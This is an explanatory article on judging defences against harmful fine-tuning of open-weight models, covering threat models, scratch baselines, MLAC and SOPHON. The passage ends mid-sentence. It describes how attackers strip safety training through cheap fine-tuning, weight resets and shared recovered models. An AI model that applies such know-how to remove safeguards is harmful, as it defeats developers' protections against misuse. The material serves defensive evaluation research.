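# Training from scratch as the baseline for judging defences against fine-tuning

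## What does a defence against fine-tuning promise, and what is it compared with?

A defence against fine-tuning is a change that a developer makes to an AI model before releasing it, to make it hard for people who download the model to retrain it for a purpose the developer wants to rule out. That purpose might be guessing a person's ethnicity from a photograph, or answering expert questions about dangerous pathogens. To find out whether the defence works, an evaluator retrains the defended model and measures how well it performs the forbidden task. The score means little unless it is compared with what the same person could have achieved with an undefended version of the model, and with no released model at all.

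### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training means running examples through the network, measuring its errors, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors. The weights usually start as random numbers, which is called "random initialisation". Before training, a randomly initialised network does no better than chance on any task.

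Developers train general-purpose models in stages. During pre-training, they feed the network an enormous and varied body of text, images or sound. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this process runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a collection of radiology images, and costs far less.

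Fine-tuning can get by with little data because much of what a new task requires is common to many tasks. A network that recognises tumours has to pick out edges and textures first, and pre-training has usually taken care of that. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much this is worth. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random initialisation and some after pre-training on ordinary text, and worked out how much more Python the first group would have needed to match the second. For a model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the answer was about 1,000 times the Python it had actually seen. When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple formula:

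$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_T$ is the amount of extra Python data that pre-training was worth, $D_F$ the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ the number of weights, and $k$ a constant. For models pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on Python, the fitted exponents were $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. Pre-training multiplies the effective amount of fine-tuning data by roughly $D_T / D_F$. Ten times as much fine-tuning data divides this multiplier by about 6.6, while a model ten times larger multiplies it by about 2.4. The head start that a defence has to take away is therefore largest for someone with a large model and few examples. It can also disappear, since with abundant Python the smallest pre-trained models ended up worse than the same models trained from scratch.

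These results come from 2021 models and a single pair of data types, so the exponents are unlikely to hold far beyond that setting, though the direction of the effect probably will. For image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) likewise found that the amount of pre-training data affected the final result most, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect.

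### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults. It loses nearly all of this control with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the copies people have already stored or passed on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch off input and output filters, which are separate software. A licence still applies legally after the download, but Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Self-Destructing Models* that to enforce it, a developer would have to identify the violator and then find a court willing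 to act. They add that Meta restricted access to its early Llama model, which leaked online anyway.

The strongest open-weight models have trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of model capability. Some developers have begun to decide whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to release the model at all. Under a policy that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in December 2026, approval to offer a model as an online service no longer implies approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In August 2025, for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to study the worst that a release might lead to.

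Training a model to refuse harmful requests, as most developers do, is one safeguard that stays in place when the weights are copied, because it changes the weights themselves. But refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can reverse it. The knowledge behind a refused answer mostly comes from pre-training and remains in the model. Reversal is also cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

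*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight language models, five of them with added defences, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. A run counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, to exclude models that the attack had wrecked. Each model was then scored from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. All 21 scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on them, so a developer can't rely on refusals to stop someone who is willing to retrain the model.

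### The threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. In the one that *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes for this field, the defender acts only once, before release. The attacker then has the weights and chooses everything that follows, including the data, the training objective, the number of updates and when to stop, and the defender cannot respond. Methods that supervise later training make sense for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but they don't help here because the defender cannot supervise the attacker's training.

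The attacker may also know about the defence. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for protecting image models, allows for an attacker who has learned that the model has this protection and tries to neutralise it. The defender has to name the restricted domain in advance and collect examples from it. The attacker will rarely have the same examples, so Deng and colleagues split each restricted training set in half, built the defence with one half and attacked with the other.

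Every such threat model needs an attack budget, which limits the data, computation and training steps the attacker may use and the number of settings they may try. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. They also assume that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computation used for pre-training, because someone with those means could train their own model without safeguards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) also excludes such attackers and leaves them to policies that govern access to computing. Training from scratch is therefore part of the threat model before any defence is tested, as the attacker's fallback if the released weights are useless to them.

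Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the retrained model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. A model that no longer refuses but can't write a coherent paragraph is of little use to anyone, so a defence that forces this outcome has worked.

### Two aims that pull against each other

The defender wants to keep permitted uses intact and make restricted uses hard to learn. Either aim is trivial without the other. Leaving the model unchanged preserves every permitted use, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong resistance to tampering by overwriting the weights with noise, though the model would then be useless. An evaluation therefore needs to report ordinary performance alongside resistance.

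"Intact" can mean two things. In the narrower sense, the protected model performs as well as before on permitted tasks without further fine-tuning. In the wider sense, people can also fine-tune it for new permitted tasks as easily as before. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats the wider condition as optional, since a model that resists all fine-tuning also resists the harmful kind. But adapting a model for their own purposes is a major reason people want open weights, and the same paper predicts pressure to undo any defence that prevents it.

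"Hard to learn" also needs defining. Henderson and colleagues distinguish two situations. If restricted data is scarce, the defence should lower the performance that an attacker can reach with the examples they have. If data is plentiful, the attacker will probably succeed eventually, and the defence should increase the computation required. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of training pushes the model past a set threshold of harm, from weak resistance, where training eventually does so but takes more steps than the attacker can run. Casper and colleagues think only weak resistance is achievable. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at most make the work onerous.

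Henderson and colleagues said that a defence should make fine-tuning so onerous that an attacker "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". Deng and colleagues adopted the same standard, requiring that fine-tuning the protected model in the restricted domain cost at least as much as training a new one.

### Three learning curves

Applying that standard takes three training runs on the same restricted data, with performance tested at intervals during each. The first run trains a randomly initialised model and gives the scratch baseline. The second fine-tunes the model without the defence and gives the unprotected baseline. The third fine-tunes the protected model.

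Suppose the restricted task is to sort photographs into ten equally common categories, so that guessing scores 10%. The following figures are invented.

| Accuracy after | 1 pass through the data | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning the unprotected model | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Fine-tuning the protected model | 12% | 35% | 70% |

After 20 passes, the unprotected model reaches 85%, 25 points ahead of the model trained from scratch. Those 25 points are the advantage the attacker gains from the released weights, and the most a defence could remove. The protected model reaches 70%, so the defence has removed 15 of the 25 points. The defence looks weaker when the protected model is compared with the unprotected model alone, as a drop of 15 points out of 85. Deng and colleagues call a result between the two baselines a partial success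 for the attacker.

The comparison in the table holds only for the training budget at which it was made. After five passes the protected model is at 35% and the fresh one at 45%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the defence had made the released weights a worse starting point than fresh ones. After twenty passes the protected model is ahead.

### New skills, removed knowledge and refusals

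The invented example involves a skill that the released model never had, as do several real experiments. Deng and colleagues tried to stop a classifier trained on one set of ten image categories from learning another set. Henderson and colleagues tried to stop a small language model that could tell a person's profession from a short biography from learning to tell the person's gender. The scratch baseline fits such cases well because a fresh network of the same design can learn the task from the restricted data alone, and the gap between it and the unprotected model is a fair measure of what pre-training contributes.

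Other defences try to stop fine-tuning from restoring knowledge that the developer has suppressed in a language model, such as expert virology learned during pre-training. Tamirisa and colleagues test this with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A fresh network trained only on the restricted data would probably do badly on them, mostly because it would barely have learned to process language. The protected model still has that ability because the defender took care to preserve it, so it may beat the scratch baseline by a wide margin even if the virology was completely removed. "From scratch" therefore has several meanings for language models, depending on whether the fresh network is first trained on some general text.

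Training from scratch is least suitable as a baseline when the defence protects refusals. The attacker doesn't need to teach the model a skill or restore its knowledge, because the model already has the ability and fine-tuning changes only whether it answers. A randomly initialised network has neither refusals nor abilities an attacker could misuse. After training on a few hundred harmful exchanges, it would produce text that neither refuses nor helps, so showing that a protected chatbot is more useful to an attacker than this network reveals almost nothing about the defence. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* uses the term "resistance" both for learning a new harmful task and for undoing safety training. That works when the defender sets a fixed threshold of harm, but it hides the difference between the two when the baseline is a randomly initialised network. For refusals,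 a more suitable baseline seems to be the paper's own preferred threshold, the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack.

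## Why is training from scratch the worst an attacker can be left with?

Someone who downloads a protected model is free to throw it away. If they have the restricted data, they can train a randomly initialised network on it, and nothing the developer did to the released weights affects that run. An attacker who gets worse results from the protected model than from a fresh network will use the fresh network. They end up with the better of two scores:

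$$\text{attacker's outcome} = \max(P, S)$$

Here $P$ is the best score from fine-tuning the protected model and $S$ is the scratch baseline, both with the same data and the same attack budget. Once $P$ has fallen to $S$, lowering it further adds no protection, because the attacker can train from scratch instead. In the invented example above, the protected model scored 35% after five passes through the data and the fresh network scored 45%. An attacker limited to five passes can therefore get 45% by training from scratch, and would still get 45% if a stronger defence had held the protected model to 12%.

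Deng and colleagues make the same point when they set out the goals of SOPHON, writing that "the worst-case scenario for the adversary is training from scratch". They call results between that and the unprotected baseline a partial success.

SOPHON's training objective rewards the model for making larger errors on the restricted task after simulated fine-tuning, and penalises errors on the original task. The reward continues even after performance on the restricted task falls below what a network trained from scratch would achieve, so the method may give up some performance on the original task for suppression that adds no protection. A margin below the scratch baseline could still be useful if it made the model more likely to withstand untried attacks. But it is an uncertain sign of robustness, since some of SOPHON's runs finished above the baseline when training continued for longer.

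An attacker may not know in advance whether it is better to start from the defended model or from scratch. They can run both, dividing the computation equally, and reach any target score with at most twice the computation the more efficient route would need alone. A defence can therefore waste some of an attacker's resources even when it can't lower their final score. Once somebody publishes the comparison, later attackers can avoid that waste.

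### Measuring the advantage of the released weights

The idea is older than SOPHON. Henderson and colleagues presented an early version of *Self-Destructing Models* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, and their 2023 paper expresses the comparison in two formulas. The first is for an attacker with little data:

$$E^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

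The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the released weights, and $\theta^r$ for random weights.
- $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the restricted task.
- $f$ is a procedure for adapting a model, such as fine-tuning at a particular learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and $f(\theta, D_n)$ is the model it produces.
- $F$ is the set of all procedures the attacker can try, so its size loosely represents their budget.
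- $M$ is the score on the restricted task, where higher is better.

The first term is the best score the attacker can get from the released weights, and the second is the best they can get from random weights with the same examples and search. After 20 passes in the invented example, $E_{\text{data}}$ is 25 points for the unprotected model and 10 points for the protected one. Henderson and colleagues write that the value for a protected model should ideally be zero or less, so that the released weights save the attacker no data.

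They then average the measure over different dataset sizes, which can hide a failure. Suppose a protected model gives an attacker with ten examples a 20-point advantage, and an attacker with 10,000 examples a 20-point disadvantage. The average is zero, which looks ideal, but the first attacker gains 20 points and the second loses nothing, because they can train from scratch instead. Counting negative values as zero before averaging would give 10 points, which is closer to what the two attackers gain.

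The second formula, for an attacker with plentiful data, measures the computation that the released weights save:

$$E^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(F, \theta^r, p) - C(F, \theta, p)$$

Here $p$ is a target score, and $C$ measures the resources used in applying procedures from $F$ to the given weights until one produces a model that reaches $p$. Henderson and colleagues allow several units for $C$, including arithmetic operations, training steps, the number of settings searched and elapsed time. The defence aims to reduce the saving to zero. They defined this measure but left experiments with it to later work.

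The choice of unit can change the result. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, present a defence that makes each training step more expensive, an effect that a count of steps would miss. They measure cost in hours of processor time, because that is what an attacker pays for, and they include the trials an attacker spends searching for good settings. The cost of reaching score $p$ on task $T$ from a protected model $g$ is then the cost of the cheapest strategy that gets there:

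$$C_T(g \to p) = \min_{A} \, C(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{perf}_T\big(A(g)\big) \ge p$$

Here $A$ ranges over every strategy the attacker could carry out, $C(A)$ is its cost, and $\text{perf}_T(A(g))$ is the score of the resulting model. Sakamoto and colleagues require this cost to be at least $\kappa$ times the cost of adapting the original model $f$, for every task and target score.

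Starting over is one of the available strategies, so it puts a limit on $\kappa$:

$$\kappa \le \frac{\text{cost of reaching } p \text{ without the released weights}}{C_T(f \to p)}$$

If fine-tuning the original model takes 100 processor-hours and building an equivalent model takes a million, no defence can increase the processor time an attacker needs more than 10,000-fold. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who could pre-train an equivalent model or distil one by training a new model to imitate the protected model's outputs. They state that no defence can withstand an attacker with the resources to do either. For large language models, the limit is so high that a defence could fall far short of it and still deter many people.

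### Why no defence can push the attacker lower

Henderson and colleagues' ideal allows for values below zero. With a complete set of attacks, however, $E_{\text{data}}$ cannot be negative. Released weights are numbers in a file, and anyone can overwrite them with random ones at almost no cost. Suppose that for every procedure $f$ in $F$, the set also contains a procedure $f'$ that first replaces all the weights with random values and then applies $f$. The first step erases whatever the defender did, so for any protected weights $\tilde\theta$:

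$$f'(\tilde\theta, D_n) = f(\theta^r, D_n)$$

The attacker's best option is at least as good as the best of these:

$$\max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\tilde\theta, D_n)\big) \;\ge\; \max_{f \in F} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

It follows that $E_{\text{data}} \ge 0$. The same reasoning applies to computation, because reaching $p$ from the protected weights never takes more computation than reaching it from scratch, plus the trivial amount needed to generate random numbers. A defence can at best achieve equality, where the released weights are exactly as useful to the attacker as random ones.

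Different random starting weights lead to slightly different scores, so $M$ has to be an average over many starts, and a small negative measurement may be noise. A defence may also change the network's design, as Sakamoto and colleagues' does. Overwriting the weights leaves the resource-intensive design in place, but an attacker who is starting over has no reason to keep it.

The proof also rules out strong resistance, which no amount of training can overcome, whenever a fresh network trained on the attacker's data could pass the threshold of harm. The attacker could then pass it by overwriting the defended model's weights and training again. In such cases, Casper and colleagues must be right that a defence can offer at most weak resistance.

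If a protected model scores clearly below the scratch baseline, the evaluator tried too narrow a range of attacks. Deng and colleagues attacked their classifiers in three ways: they fine-tuned all the weights, reset the final layer and trained only that layer, or reset the final layer and trained everything. All three attacks start from nearly all of the released weights. Henderson and colleagues searched over learning rates, the number of examples per update, the number of steps and which layers to leave unchanged, but none of these options discards the weights either. Both papers report the scratch run separately, so a reader can still use their results by taking the higher of the attack score and the scratch score.

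Researchers use a similar check when studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to increase the permitted alteration until the attacks succeed every time. With no limit on the alteration, an attacker could replace the whole input, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. Overwriting all the weights is the corresponding extreme for fine-tuning.

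*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test that evaluators could adopt. The evaluator modifies the defence so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack also fails there, its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

A fine-tuned model can also perform worse than one trained from scratch without any defence. Hernandez and colleagues found this with their smallest pre-trained models when Python code was abundant, and called it "ossification". They estimated how much Python a model needs to get within 1% of the best result that unlimited data would give. Even with 10 or 100 times that amount, their small pre-trained models still did worse than models trained from scratch. They thought better training settings might close the gap, but did not test this.

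*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reproduced the effect deliberately by pre-training on heavily repeated text. The effect was large only with extreme repetition, when repeated text made up 90% of the training. The fine-tuned model then performed like a model 1.6 times smaller trained from scratch. An evaluator who finds that a protected model performs worse than one trained from scratch should therefore check that the unprotected model performs better than one trained from scratch. If it doesn't, the released weights gave the attacker no advantage even without the defence, so the defence deserves no credit for the result.

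A simpler setting makes the limit easier to see. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse an attacker who leaves the released model unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features, the numbers into which the model converts each input. How fast this training goes depends on the condition number, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, which compares the steepest and the flattest curvature of the error surface. For simple gradient descent, they give the bound

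$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{t} \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w_t$ is the classifier's weights after $t$ steps and $w^*$ the best possible weights. A large condition number means slow learning. By their definition, a model is protected if the condition number for the harmful task is much larger with the model's features than with the raw data.

Suppose the condition number is 10 for the raw data and 1,000 for the protected features. To reduce the squared distance from the best weights to 1% of its starting value, the bound requires 44 steps on the raw data and about 4,600 on the features. But this attacker can ignore the features and train on the raw data in 44 steps. Raising the features' condition number to a million would make them look far more secure without slowing the attacker. The defence also affects only the speed of training. When the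 features are an invertible linear transformation of the data, as they can be in this setting, the best classifier built on them is exactly as good as the best one built on the raw data.

### Resetting part of the network

At best, a defence leaves the attacker no better off than training from scratch, and it may fall short of that. An attacker can also keep some layers of the released model and replace others with random weights. Each such mixture is another procedure in $F$, so any mixture that beats the scratch baseline gives the attacker an advantage. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that resetting parts of the network could help an attacker escape the poor starting point that the defence creates. But they expect the attacker to lose some of the benefit of the released model, because each reset layer loses what it learned in the expensive pre-training.

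How much a reset harms a model varies a good deal, judging by experiments on models with no defence. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) worked with a 12-layer version of BERT, an early language model. They kept the first few layers, replaced the rest with random weights and fine-tuned the whole network on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The value of a layer's pretrained weights depended on the task. For deciding whether a sentence answers a question, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers, whereas for film reviews, losing the middle layers did the most harm.

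The early layers mattered more with larger datasets, perhaps because the network could relearn the later ones. When Tamkin and colleagues kept every layer but shuffled their order, the network did little better than a randomly initialised one. Much of the value of pre-training therefore lies in how the layers work together.

A partial reset can even help. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), resetting BERT's top layers to random weights sped up fine-tuning and improved average results on every dataset tested, apparently because those layers had become too specialised for the pre-training task. Resetting too many layers removed generally useful features, and the gains stopped or reversed. Henderson and colleagues' assumption that resets hinder fine-tuning doesn't always hold for ordinary models. Protected models could behave differently, because a defence may alter every layer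 and the defender can anticipate resets. Deng and colleagues, for example, built SOPHON partly against simulated attacks that reset the final layer.

To make fine-tuning as hard as training from scratch, a defence would have to make every part of the network useless for the restricted task while keeping it useful for permitted ones. Zheng and colleagues show that this can be impossible in their linear setting. If the inputs for the two tasks vary most strongly along the same directions, in the same order, no set of features can make the restricted task as slow as possible to learn while making the permitted task as fast as possible. Deep networks are more flexible, but the same conflict probably exists when the two tasks are closely related, since both then rely on the same features.

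### What the argument assumes

Training from scratch is a useful fallback only for an attacker with enough restricted data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the attacker has enough data to achieve meaningful harmful performance, but enough for fine-tuning may be far too little for training from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their formula to estimate that a model the size of GPT-3, pre-trained on text and given almost no Python, would match a model trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. When examples are scarce, $S$ is close to chance, so a defence that held fine-tuning to that level would leave the attacker with almost nothing.

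The opposite happens with easy tasks. Henderson and colleagues found that a randomly initialised model could learn to tell a person's gender from a short biography with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples. Pre-training could barely improve on that, so they made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their". On the original biographies, even a perfect defence would have protected hardly anyone. $E_{\text{data}} = 0$ means only that the released weights don't help the attacker, who may still be able to do the restricted task well.

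The argument also assumes that the attacker has the resources to train a model fully from scratch, but the threat models for language models exclude attackers who do. The limit $\max(P, S)$ still applies to the remaining attackers, but $S$ is now the score a fresh network can reach with their resources. For a large language model, this score may be no better than chance. Comparing the protected model with a fully trained fresh one would then make the defence look better than it is, because the attacker could not have trained the fresh one.

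For narrow tasks, training from scratch can take less compute than the size of the released model suggests. Hernandez and colleagues found that with a fixed amount of data, models trained from scratch stop improving beyond a certain size, while pre-trained models continue to improve. An attacker training from scratch on a small dataset can therefore use a much smaller network than the released model with little loss in performance.

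Attackers can share a model once its protection has been undone, so the budget that matters may be a group's. Sakamoto and colleagues describe how an attacker's best choice depends on their resources. Someone with a small budget or a single task will fine-tune the protected model directly. Someone with several tasks who can afford to undo the protection once can reuse the recovered model for all of them, and can pass it on to others, who then spend almost nothing. A defence that most individuals can't afford to undo could therefore fail if one well-funded person shares the result. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training.

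Finally, the argument assumes that the attacker has no better substitute. Henderson and colleagues point out, in discussing restrictions on access, that malicious users can simply turn to an equally capable open model if there is one. The same applies to a protected release. If $A$ is the best score the attacker can get by fine-tuning some other available model, their outcome is

$$\max(P, S, A)$$

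If $U$ is the unprotected baseline, a defence can take away at most $U - \max(S, A)$, or nothing if $A$ is at least as large as $U$. The other model could come from a competitor or be an earlier, unprotected version of the same model that people have already downloaded. A developer whose model is well ahead of everything else available can remove up to $U - S$, until someone releases a comparable model without the defence.

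## What did the first defences tested against this baseline show?

Researchers first made this comparison on models small enough to train from scratch many times. Henderson and colleagues used a tiny language model, and Deng and colleagues used image models. Both found that a protected model could be as bad as random weights, or worse, as a starting point for the restricted task. But random weights did fairly well in some of these tests, so the attacker lost much less than it first appears.

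### A defence that rehearses the attack

Henderson and colleagues built on adversarial censoring, an older method for removing information from a network. The method trains a small extra classifier to predict the restricted label from the network's features, and adjusts the network until the predictions fail. It does not account for someone later retraining the network itself.

Their own method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), includes that later training. It uses meta-learning, which chooses a model's weights based on how well the model will perform after further training. Researchers normally use this to find weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, but MLAC uses it to find weights that adapt badly to one task.

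Each training step contains two loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker: it attaches an output layer for the restricted task to a copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy for $K$ steps. The outer loop measures the errors of the copy after each of those steps, using other restricted examples. It then goes back to the weights from before the fine-tuning and changes them so that the same attack would have gone worse. Each change is a small step towards reducing

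$$L_{\text{permitted}} - \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_K}{K}$$

Here $L_{\text{permitted}}$ is the error on the permitted task, and $L_k$ is the error on the restricted task after $k$ simulated steps. The change lowers $L_{\text{permitted}}$ and raises the average of the $L_k$. Without the $L_{\text{permitted}}$ term, training could raise the error on the restricted task just by wrecking the network.

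Training also strengthens the simulated attacker by adjusting its output layer and learning rate to reduce errors on the restricted task. The outer loop is designed to increase those same errors, so the defence has to work against a stronger attacker.

On a task with only two possible answers, a network that always gives the wrong one has a very high error, but an attacker can swap its answers and have a perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues therefore gave the simulated attacker the best linear correction of its outputs before measuring the error. This improved the blocking slightly, on average, across their settings.

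### The gender-identification experiment

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, and the biographies with neutral pronouns described earlier. The defence had to keep the model from identifying a person's gender while preserving its ability to identify their profession. After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, Henderson and colleagues attacked the model with training sets of different sizes. For each attack, they ran an automatic search over 50 combinations of settings, and repeated the search six times with different random seeds and examples.

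They also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The search selected settings by scoring models on the whole evaluation set, which an attacker with only a few labelled biographies would not have.

At every dataset size, the protected model identified gender almost exactly as well as a randomly initialised one, so the advantage of the released weights, $E_{\text{data}}$, was close to zero. Adversarial censoring had no visible effect on performance after fine-tuning. It is MLAC without the simulated steps or output correction, so the difference between the two methods must come mostly from simulating the attack.

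With $K = 16$ simulated attack steps, the protected model stayed close to the random one even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, about 60 times as long. This matters because a defender can't practically simulate every attack in full, so a defence that worked only for the simulated number of steps would be of little use. However, the test used a very small model and attack data from the same collection of biographies.

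On the permitted task, the protected model learned professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, as expected, because MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues take this only as evidence that weights exist which resist one task and still adapt well to another. They left finding such weights without first training on the permitted task to later work. They also left out attacks that add small trainable modules to a model instead of changing all its weights.

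### Non-transferable learning

A separate line of work on image classifiers began with the protection of intellectual property. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted a model's owner to control which data the model works on. In one of their examples, a company trains a recommendation system on data from adults and prevents its use on teenagers. Their training objective is

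$$L = L_S - \min(\beta, \; \alpha \, L_A \, L_{\text{dis}})$$

where $L_S$ is the error on permitted data, $L_A$ the error on restricted data, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ a measure of how differently the network represents the two. The constant $\alpha$ scales the second part and $\beta$ caps it, so that it can't dominate the first.

Wang and colleagues wrote that if the objective only raised the error, fine-tuning the final classifier on a small number of labelled restricted examples could easily restore performance. That was one reason they also pushed the representations apart. But their robustness tests used six methods for removing watermarks, which are hidden features that let an owner prove a model is theirs. Someone who removes a watermark wants the model to keep doing its permitted task, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker who trains the model on restricted data.

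That gap persisted for several years. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) list 11 methods in this tradition and note that the original papers tested only three of them, including SOPHON, against attackers with restricted data. They also report that in some cases fine-tuning on less than a tenth of the permitted data was enough to undo the protection, so an attacker may not need restricted data.

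### How SOPHON works

SOPHON, the method of Deng and colleagues, also simulates the attack, but it alternates between two kinds of update. A suppression update simulates several fine-tuning runs of 50 steps each, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples used per step). It adds up the restricted-task performance of all the intermediate models and changes the starting weights to lower the total. A reinforcement update is an ordinary training step on the original task, which restores some of the performance that suppression removed from that task.

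Computing the suppression update exactly would require tracking how each change to the starting weights affects the whole simulated run. SOPHON saves computation by using an approximation that ignores part of this dependence. Its simulated fine-tuning still totals 120,000 steps, with three simulated runs per update and 800 rounds, compared with a reported 5,000 steps for the attack in the main experiment.

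The obvious way to suppress a task is to train in reverse, increasing the error that an attacker would try to reduce. For classifiers, the usual error measure is cross-entropy, $-\log \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The size of each adjustment depends on the gradient, which is $\hat{y} - 1$ with respect to the network's raw score for the correct answer. This gradient shrinks as the network improves in normal training, but in reverse training it grows as the network gets worse, from a size of 0.1 when $\hat{y}$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $\hat{y}$ is 0.01. The error also has no upper limit. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, it jumped abruptly or stopped being a valid number.

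They replaced cross-entropy with a measure that the defender can reduce in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1 - \hat{y})$$

Its gradient with respect to the same score is $\hat{y}$, which falls from 0.9 to 0.01 as the suppression succeeds, so training stabilises. A second option trains the network to give every answer the same probability. The first option needs labelled restricted examples and targets one task, such as guessing ethnicity from a face, so the network may still be able to learn other tasks that use faces. The second needs only the images and suppresses every kind of classification on them. Deng and colleagues used the two measures more than 200 times and saw no unstable runs.

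### The CIFAR-10 results

For the main experiment, Deng and colleagues used CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights. Its original task was ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished categories of photograph. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, so that guessing scores 10%. They repeated each run five times and report these average accuracies after 20 passes through the data:

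| Starting point | Original task, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, all weights trained | CIFAR-10, final layer reset, all weights trained | CIFAR-10, final layer reset, only that layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

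Non-transferable learning gave no protection, although the model's score of 10.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning looks like success. When all the weights were trained, the model still scored only 11.7% after one pass, but it reached 72.5% after five. The method also reduced accuracy on the original task more than SOPHON did.

SOPHON kept all three attacks far below the scratch baseline, though some longer runs with other optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights) ended above it. On the original task, the error rate rose from 0.4% to 3.8%. With 500 test images, that is about 19 mistakes instead of two, which might matter a good deal in some applications.

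It isn't clear how much data the attacker had. Deng and colleagues describe giving the defender and the attacker half of the restricted training set each, which would leave the attacker with 25,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At 200 images per step, one pass through 25,000 images would take 125 steps, but the paper gives 250 steps per pass and 5,000 for all 20 passes, which matches the full set. The totals for other batch sizes also match the full set, with 20,000 steps at 50 images each and 4,000 at 250. The instructions published with the code describe one script for testing all three starting points, but not how it divides the data.

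If the attack used all 50,000 images, some of them were also used to build the defence, and SOPHON might do worse against an attacker who uses new ones. Alternatively, only the step counts may be wrong. The comparison with the scratch baseline probably holds in either case, because the same script trains the random network, presumably on the same images.

Outside tests have been less favourable. Hong and colleagues tested five defences, including SOPHON, against 15 attacks in a common framework and found the defences' robustness unsatisfactory.

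### How much the attacker loses

When the attacker fine-tunes all the weights, SOPHON lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy from 84.8% to 15.2%, a drop of 69.6 points. But an attacker with the same data can train a fresh CAFormer and get 62.7%. The effective reduction is therefore

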